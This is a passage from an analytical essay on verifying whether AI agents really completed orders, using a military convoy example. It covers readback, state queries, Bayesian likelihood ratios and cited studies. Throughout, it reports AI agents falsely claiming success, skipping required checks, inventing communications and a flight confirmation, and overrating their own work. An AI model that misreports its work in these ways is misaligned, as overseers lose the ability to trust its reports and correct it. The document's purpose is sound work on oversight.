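The movement database is the right source for a reply, but if the network loses that reply, the agent can't tell whether the change went through. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, writes this as O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit), where O is what the agent observes and s is the actual state of the system. The agent can't work out which state the system is in by reasoning better, but developers can give it a way to look up the result.

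Wang ran a controlled trial to test the value of looking up the result. The trial had 144 pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair used the same model, task, starting state and fault. In only one of the two runs, the agent had access to a postcondition check on the system's real state. Wang planted misleading replies, some reporting success when the change had not happened and others reporting failure when it had.

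The check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 37.5), or 40 fewer incorrect claims over the 144 pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for 23 of the 40 and Qwen 3.7 Plus for 17, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reduction. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but was already cautious enough to avoid the errors the check was meant to prevent.

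In a smaller test, a task with several parts succeeded only partly, but the reply overstated the result. The check reduced incorrect claims by 52 percentage points over 27 pairs. Similarly, the agent handling the convoy order might change the departure time but fail to notify the depot.

Wang's trial is good evidence that giving an agent access to the real state can correct its reports when the replies it receives are wrong. The figures don't show how often agents make incorrect claims in ordinary work, because Wang planted the faults and most of the systems were simulated.

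But in Wang's trial, the agent still wrote the final claim. An officer would have stronger evidence if a separate program queried the database and showed him the result. Before the agent started, the program would read record 4471 and save the old departure time. After the agent reported completion, the program would use its own read-only account to read the record again and compare the departure time with the one in the movement plan. If the record still showed 0600, the officer would see the mismatch whatever the agent had written.

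The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol gives long-running tasks durable identifiers, so a user's program can check their status later. According to Wang, however, the revision doesn't determine what evidence is enough to establish that a particular change took effect. Someone who knows the movement system has to decide that.

### Spoken readback and instrument readback

In what engineers call instrument readback, a program sends a setting to a device and then reads the current setting from it. Unlike a pilot's readback, this reading comes after the action and from the equipment that was supposed to change.

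*RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (Li and Fan, 2026) describes an agent that works this way with laboratory radio equipment. Li and Fan connected it to a vector network analyzer, an instrument that measures how cables, antennas and other components transmit and reflect radio signals. A user might type "Set the center frequency to 3.5 GHz". The language model turns the request into a structured task, but it can't send commands to the instrument. A conventional program does that, using command sequences that the developers have already tested.

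After each command, the program reads back the setting, queries the instrument for errors or checks the format of its output. It updates its record of the instrument's state only if the check succeeds. If the values don't match or the instrument doesn't respond, the program stops, marks the state as invalid and reports which step failed. The language model may write a summary for the user only after the program has finished the checks.

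Li and Fan tried the system on 16 tasks with a real analyzer. It completed 15 and refused the other because a rule protected the instrument's calibration. It got the same result with a large language model and a much smaller one. They did not test a version without readback, so the result can't show how many errors readback prevented. Sixteen tasks are also too few to reveal rare faults.

Instrument readback also has limits. A signal generator may correctly report that its output power is 10 dBm (10 milliwatts) while a loose cable keeps the signal from reaching the antenna. The readback is good evidence that the generator was set as ordered, but the officer needs a receiver at the other end to verify that an order to transmit was carried out. Some devices may return the last value requested instead of the one in force, and then the readback is little better than a spoken one.

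### A robot that needs evidence for its claims

Physical tasks often have no setting to read back. A robot may have to infer from camera images whether it has pressed a button, and a language model can get this wrong. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes language models as "fluent proposers, not reliable reporters", presents a system that checks such claims before the robot acts on them.

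In one robot system, a model looks at recent camera frames and writes a line in the robot's memory, such as "completed: press the first button". A second model uses the memory to choose the next step, without seeing the images. If the line is false, the second model will send the robot to the next step too early. A checking program therefore compares each claim with what a separate image-recognition model, called an object detector, finds in the frames.

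The program admits a claim that the images support and defers one whose evidence hasn't appeared yet. It corrects a claim that gives the wrong position for an object, and it rejects duplicates and the kinds of claims that the models can't judge reliably. In one run, the model wrote that the robot had pressed the first button, but the detector still found the button in every frame, so the program deferred the claim and the robot tried again. When the button disappeared under the robot's gripper, the program accepted that the robot had pressed it.

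Across sixteen simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 66.0% of attempts with the checks and 51.2% without them. Deferral mattered most in two tasks that depended on whether the robot had completed each button press. Without it, the success rate fell from 84% to 57% in one and from 36% to 13% in the other.

About nine of the 15 percentage points of overall gain came from two tasks in which the robot had to copy a route. The model could not distinguish clockwise from counterclockwise movement in the images, so Liu and colleagues had the program calculate the direction and replace the model's claim. A logistics cell could similarly have the movement system, rather than the agent, fill in the departure time on a completion report.

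The checks helped a smaller model more, raising its success rate from 32.3% to 57.4%, possibly because a weaker model makes more false claims for the program to catch. The results come only from simulation. The button check is also indirect, since it relies on the gripper hiding the button from the camera, and a gripper might do that to a real button by hovering over it without pressing it.

### Where independent evidence can still mislead

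Some effects are hard to observe from outside. Suppose an officer orders a cyber agent to disable an enemy server, and the server stops answering. The agent may have disabled it, or the enemy may have unplugged it or moved its work to another machine. An outside sensor can confirm that the server has stopped answering, but not why it stopped or whether the enemy has lost anything. Battle damage analysts face the same problem when a radar stops transmitting after an attack, because its crew may have switched it off to hide.

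Other effects take time. If an agent orders spare parts for delivery on Friday, nobody can confirm the delivery on Monday. The supplier can confirm that the order exists, but the parts could still arrive late. The officer needs a second check on Friday, and somebody has to be responsible for making it.

An enemy can also deceive sensors. A false GPS signal can make a truck's tracker report the wrong position, and a dummy vehicle can look like a real one from the air. Such evidence may be fully independent of the agent and still be false. Adding sensors helps only if the same trick doesn't fool them all. If two trackers are each wrong one time in twenty and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in 400. But if both depend on the same GPS signal and an enemy falsifies it, the second tracker adds almost nothing. A guard who counts the trucks at the gate would be a better second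 source.

A check can also test for the wrong thing. If an agent takes 0900 to mean Coordinated Universal Time when the officer meant local time, a program that looks only for "0900" in the record will miss the mistake. An agent that writes its own test will probably build the same misreading into it. The expected result should therefore come from the movement plan or from someone who has read the order separately. Even then, the check will not catch a wrong time in the plan.

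Damage that nobody thought to look for is harder to detect. A query may confirm that the convoy's departure is now 0900 but not reveal that the agent also canceled another unit's escort to free up the time. For this reason, Zhu and Cai include side effects and compliance with policy in their definition of verifiable work. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found violations of procedure in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the customer service test had scored as successes. Some agents had skipped required checks or invented communications but still left the database in the right state.

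Comparing the whole database before and after the task would reveal more, but on a busy system it would also show hundreds of changes by other people. The database's history can narrow these down to changes from the agent's account, if the agent has its own account and can't edit the history. Limiting the agent's permissions is often easier. If its account can change only the departure time of one convoy and send messages to two addresses, it can't cancel another unit's escort, and the officer has only three things to check.

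## How much each step of the protocol adds for an AI agent

An officer who gives an agent dozens of orders a day can't inspect everything, even if each order leaves only three things to check. He has to decide which replies to rely on and which records to open, based on how much each reply should change his confidence that the agent carried out the order.

### Updating the odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If an agent carries out three orders in four, the odds that it will carry out the next one are 3 to 1. The officer can estimate these prior odds from the agent's results on similar orders. Once a reply arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

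odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reply if the agent carried out the order, divided by the probability of the same reply if it did not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 10 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 30 to 1, which raises the probability from 75% to about 97%.

Readback has a ratio close to 1 for an AI agent. Suppose agents read the order back correctly before every success and before 95% of failures. The ratio is then 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and a correct readback raises a 78% chance of success to only 79%. Nobody has measured the 95%, and the real figure could well be higher. An acceptance adds even less if the agent accepts every order.

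But readback can also improve the odds themselves, because the officer can correct any mistake that it exposes.

### What "done" is worth

Advani's customer service data allow an estimate of how much a completion report should raise a user's confidence that the task succeeded. Agents succeeded in 1,404 of the 1,797 airline conversations, or 78%, and falsely claimed success in about 177 of the 393 failures, or 45%. If every successful agent also claimed success, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, and a claim of success should raise a user's confidence from 78% to about 89% (1,404 true claims out of 1,581).

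The calculation leaves out the ambiguous failures, which made up 17% of the airline failures. If the user took the closing messages in all of those failures as claims of success, the figure would fall to 85%.

| Setting | Success rate before the report | Likelihood ratio of a claim | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 2.2 | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 2.1 | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 29 | Over 99% |
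| File review | 32% | At most 1.9 | At most 47% |

A claim is much stronger evidence of success in the telecom setting, where knowing that an agent from the same set of models had made one raised the probability that it had succeeded from 89% to over 99%. That result rests on only 15 false claims, and counting the ambiguous failures as claims would lower it to about 97%, but the contrast with the airline setting would remain.

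The ratio also depends on the model. At the airline's success rate, a claim of success would justify about 96% confidence if the agent falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, as GPT-5.2 did, and about 82% if it did so in 79% of them, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview did.

The two AppWorld agent designs that never recorded a failure are the extreme case, with a ratio of exactly 1 among runs with a status. But they recorded no status in 44% of their runs. A recorded "success" did at least show that the agent had reached the end of its work instead of stopping partway.

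In the OverclaimBench file reviews, Smyth and colleagues counted 366 runs in which the agent opened every file and 409 in which it falsely claimed a complete review. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs, only 47% of the 775 claims would be true. At best, 18 of 26 claims would be true for Grok-4.6 and none of 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are generous because the study's test for opening a file is lenient. Only about 220 runs covered every line that the researchers could track, so if "complete" means every line, at most 35% of the claims were true.

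### Agents that finish without saying so

The assumption that every successful agent claims success is doubtful for at least one recent model. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told agents in the same telecom simulation to end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage they had reached. A program compared each tag with the state of the system. GPT-6 Astra tagged finished work as finished only 48.1% of the time.

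If airline agents reported their successes that rarely and still claimed success in 45% of failures, the likelihood ratio would be 1.07, and a claim would raise the probability of success from 78% to only 79%. But GPT-6 Astra also rarely reported completion too early, using the "completed" tag at most once in 956 messages sent before the work was finished. In this setting, the tag was therefore strong evidence that the work was finished, but its absence was only weak evidence that it wasn't.

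An officer can't assume that result holds for other work. In the robot tests, the same model declared 71% of its failed tasks complete. The tags are also an easier test than the final report of a task that has gone wrong, because they cover every stage of a conversation, including many points when the work was obviously unfinished.

The starting odds also matter. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a claim with the airline's ratio raises the probability that it succeeded to about 99.5%, which hardly affects what the officer should do. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the same claim raises the probability to about 49%, which is too low to act on.

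### Why asking again adds little

An officer who doubts a "done" may ask, "Are you sure?" The agent will probably repeat itself for the same reason that it gave the first answer. If it always repeats a true claim and repeats a false one 95% of the time, a repeated "done" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.05, and the officer's confidence in an airline claim stays at about 89%. If the second answer were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 2.2 again and raise his confidence to 95%.

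A fresh copy of the model does only slightly better than this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked another agent built on the same model to review each finished repair and estimate the probability that it was correct. Reviewers based on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%.

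The reviewers could barely tell good repairs from bad ones. This is a bigger problem than overconfidence, which the officer could easily correct by discounting every estimate by the same amount. Given one good and one bad repair, the reviewers would have rated the good one higher 51–58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did slightly better when they estimated the probability of success before seeing any repair, although the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer.

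Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per repair. Reviewers based on Claude and Gemini got better at telling good repairs from bad ones, but those based on GPT did not, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

Polling different models isn't a safe remedy either, because models that agree may be making the same mistake. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed, before any repair was written, on whether it would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

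### What an outside check adds

Now suppose a separate program queries the changed system. Assume it passes 98% of work the agent did and 5% of work the agent did not do, and that its errors are independent of the agent's. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.05, or 19.6.

The check would pass about 1,376 of the 1,404 true airline claims and 9 of the 177 false ones. A claim that passes is therefore 99.4% likely to be true. If a claim fails, the agent still has about a one-in-seven chance of having done the work, so the officer should look before ordering it done again.

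Most of this confidence comes from the check. If the officer ignored the agent's report and relied only on the query, a pass would leave him 98.6% confident. With only the report, he would be 89% confident.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent's errors and the check's errors are independent. Suppose that one false claim in five comes from a misreading that is also built into the check, as when the agent and the program both take 0900 to be in the wrong time zone. The check would then pass about 42 false claims instead of 9, and the officer's confidence would fall from 99.4% to 97%.

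### Which fault each check would expose

These percentages combine all kinds of failure, but a check may always catch one kind and never catch another. The table applies each reply and check to the convoy order, which was to move the departure from 0600 to 0900 and notify the escort and the depot. The state query is a program that reads the convoy's record and compares its departure time with the movement plan. The outside observer is a guard at the motor pool gate who notes which trucks leave, when, and with what escort.

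"Yes" means the reply, or its absence, would expose the fault. "Maybe" means this depends on what the agent writes or what the officer does. "Late" means the fault would be discovered only after the trucks had left or failed to leave.

| Fault | Receipt | Readback | Acceptance | Completion report | State query | Outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Late |
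| Wrong time | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes | Late |
| Wrong convoy | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes | Late |
| Accepted but not begun | No | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Late |
| Write rejected | No | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Late |
| Escort not notified | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Late |
| Record changed, but convoy left at 0600 | No | No | No | No | No | Late |
| Unordered extra change | No | No | No | Maybe | No | No |

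If the order is lost, the officer gets no receipt, readback or acceptance, and the absence of any one of these should prompt him to send the order again. He would also notice that the completion report was missing, but only if he had decided when to expect it.

A readback exposes a wrong time only if the agent's words differ from what the officer meant, so it can miss confusion over time zones or the officer's own typing error. The state query catches both errors because the expected time comes from the plan.

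An agent can change the wrong convoy's departure time in two ways. It may misread the order, or it may read the order correctly and then open the wrong record. A readback that names the convoy would reveal the first error. The state query exposes both, since the right convoy's record still shows 0600, but the officer needs the database's history of changes to find out which other convoy will now leave at 0900.

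The next two faults look the same to the officer. The agent reads the order back and accepts it, but the departure time never changes, either because the database rejects the change or because the agent never starts. An agent whose change was rejected would report this if it were honest, and one that never started might miss its deadline, but either could also write "done". The query shows 0600 in both cases. The agent's log can show whether the agent tried to make the change and what error came back.

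The query misses the escort because it reads only the departure record. The completion report is also especially weak here. Wang and colleagues gave agents scripted tasks much like the convoy order, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, and stopped them after the first step. Agents falsely reported the whole task complete in 6.2% of responses. When the researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it, the rate rose to 64.4%.

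The agents may have meant that they had nothing left to do, which was true. But an officer who reads "completed" will assume that someone has told the escort. He can reduce the risk by asking the agent to report on the departure, the escort and the depot separately. An acknowledgment sent straight from the escort to the officer would be better.

Every reply can be correct even if the trucks still leave at 0600 after the record is changed, perhaps because the drivers were using a schedule printed the night before. A completion report that the departure record now shows 0900 is true, and the query confirms it. Only the guard sees the trucks leave, though a call from the gate might still let the officer turn them around.

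The last fault is the hardest to find. If the agent also canceled another unit's escort, the query of this convoy's record would still pass and the guard at this gate would see nothing wrong. Unless the agent mentioned the cancellation, only the database's history would reveal it.

An agent's mistake can also produce records that look like confirmation. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced a flight booking was confirmed without checking the page. It then created two real calendar entries with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Similarly, an agent that wrongly believes it has changed the convoy's departure may tell the depot to expect the trucks later. If the depot then tells the officer that it has the new time, it is only repeating the agent's claim.

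For this order, the state query is the most useful step for the effort it takes. A computer can run it in a moment, and it exposes five of the eight faults, in time to fix them if it runs before 0600. A separate receipt adds nothing once the officer has a readback, and acceptance is worth requesting only from an agent that sometimes refuses.

### What the protocol still buys

The protocol is still useful despite the low likelihood ratios, because it can provide more than evidence of execution. Its clearest benefit is that it can catch an ambiguity before the agent acts. If the officer spends ten seconds on each readback and finds one misunderstanding in every hundred orders, he spends about 17 minutes per misunderstanding found. That is time well spent for convoys, because a wrong departure time could easily waste hours for drivers, escort and depot. Readbacks may not be worth the time for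 draft emails, which he will read anyway.

The protocol also lets him set deadlines. If the order goes out at 0400, he expects a completion report by 0430, and he has heard nothing by 0431, he still has an hour and a half to telephone the motor pool. Asking for progress reports may help less. In the telecom simulation, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 named the right stage 99% of the time before it acted and 87% of the time after it finished, but only 11.5% of the time during the work. Its wrong answers usually named a stage it had already passed. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time during the work, so newer models may be better at this.

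When several agents could take an order, acceptance by one of them can settle which has the job. The officer then knows which log to open, and two agents are kept from making the same change. An agent can't bear responsibility, so the unit also has to name a person who does. The simplest choice is whoever must confirm the result by the deadline.

A completion report also gives the officer a claim he can test, especially if it names the record and the new time. If the claim turns out to be false, the unit learns something about the agent. If the agent just stopped working without reporting, the officer would have less to compare with the database, and the unit could never learn how reliable the agent's "done" is.

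### Delay and false assurance

The agent writes its replies in seconds, so the delay comes mostly from the people who read them and from programs that wait for them. Making the work depend on an acknowledgment also adds another way for it to fail. Wang and colleagues compared two ways for a program to decide when an agent should stop. The program either read a status marker that the agent had to write or waited until the agent made no further tool calls. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the marker (95% confidence interval 7 to 19), and 22.7% of the sessions with markers ended because the agent left the marker out. The two versions also had different instructions, so the marker may not explain the whole difference.

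A false "done" can also stop the work. Wang and colleagues looked at 17 widely used programs for running agents and found that 13 normally rely on a signal from the model to decide when to stop. If an agent in one of these programs wrongly signals that it has finished, the work stays unfinished unless someone notices.

False assurance is the more serious problem, because a reassuring reply can lead people to stop checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect but still passed the automatic checks that participants could run. Although the researchers had warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

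Finding a defect took effort, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Everyone saw the checks pass, so the experiment can't show how many more defects people would have found without that reassurance. It does show that a warning about a check's limits may not be enough to make people look further.

Participants also seem to have been cautious only briefly after a failure. When a hidden defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. An officer who catches his agent in a false report may check the next order carefully and then relax. It would be safer for a program to query the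 record after every order.

Whether reports do more good than harm depends on how many runs the officer would inspect without them. Suppose that, in the airline counts, he follows up every run without a claim of success and inspects 10% of the runs with one. He would miss about 159 of the 393 failures. To do as well without reports, he would have to inspect about 60% of all runs, or some 1,070 instead of 158, so the reports save him a lot of work. But if he used to inspect every run, relying on the reports in this way would make him miss about 159 failures that he used to catch.

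### If agents became better at judging their own work

These ratios describe particular models and may improve. Better-calibrated agents, whose confidence matches how often they are right, would presumably write "done" less often after a failure. If airline agents falsely claimed success in 5% of their failures instead of 45%, a claim alone would justify 98.6% confidence, about as much as the outside check gives on its own. The telecom results suggest that agents can already perform this well in some settings.

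For its reports to be more useful, an agent has to give different reports after successes and failures. Calibration isn't quite the right goal, because it doesn't require this. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks could report "35% likely to be correct" every time and be perfectly calibrated, yet its reports would add nothing to what the officer already knew. Kaddour and colleagues came close to this case when they applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates. The correction removed nearly all of the miscalibration but left the model just as poor at telling good repairs from bad ones.

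Even an agent that did this perfectly could report only on what it had access to. It could truthfully say that the record shows 0900 and that it doesn't know whether the trucks have left, but the officer would still need the guard to find out.

To show that an agent's reports have become reliable, a unit would need to save each completion report before anyone checked it, then record whether it matched evidence that the agent could not alter. It would have to check all the reports or a random sample, since checking only suspicious ones would give a misleading rate. It would also need to record when the agent honestly admitted failure and when it finished a task without saying so, because both affect the likelihood ratio.

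If the unit checked 300 randomly chosen claims and found none false, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's claims on that kind of order were false. It might then check one claim in ten for routine orders and go back to checking every claim whenever the developer changed the model or its tools.
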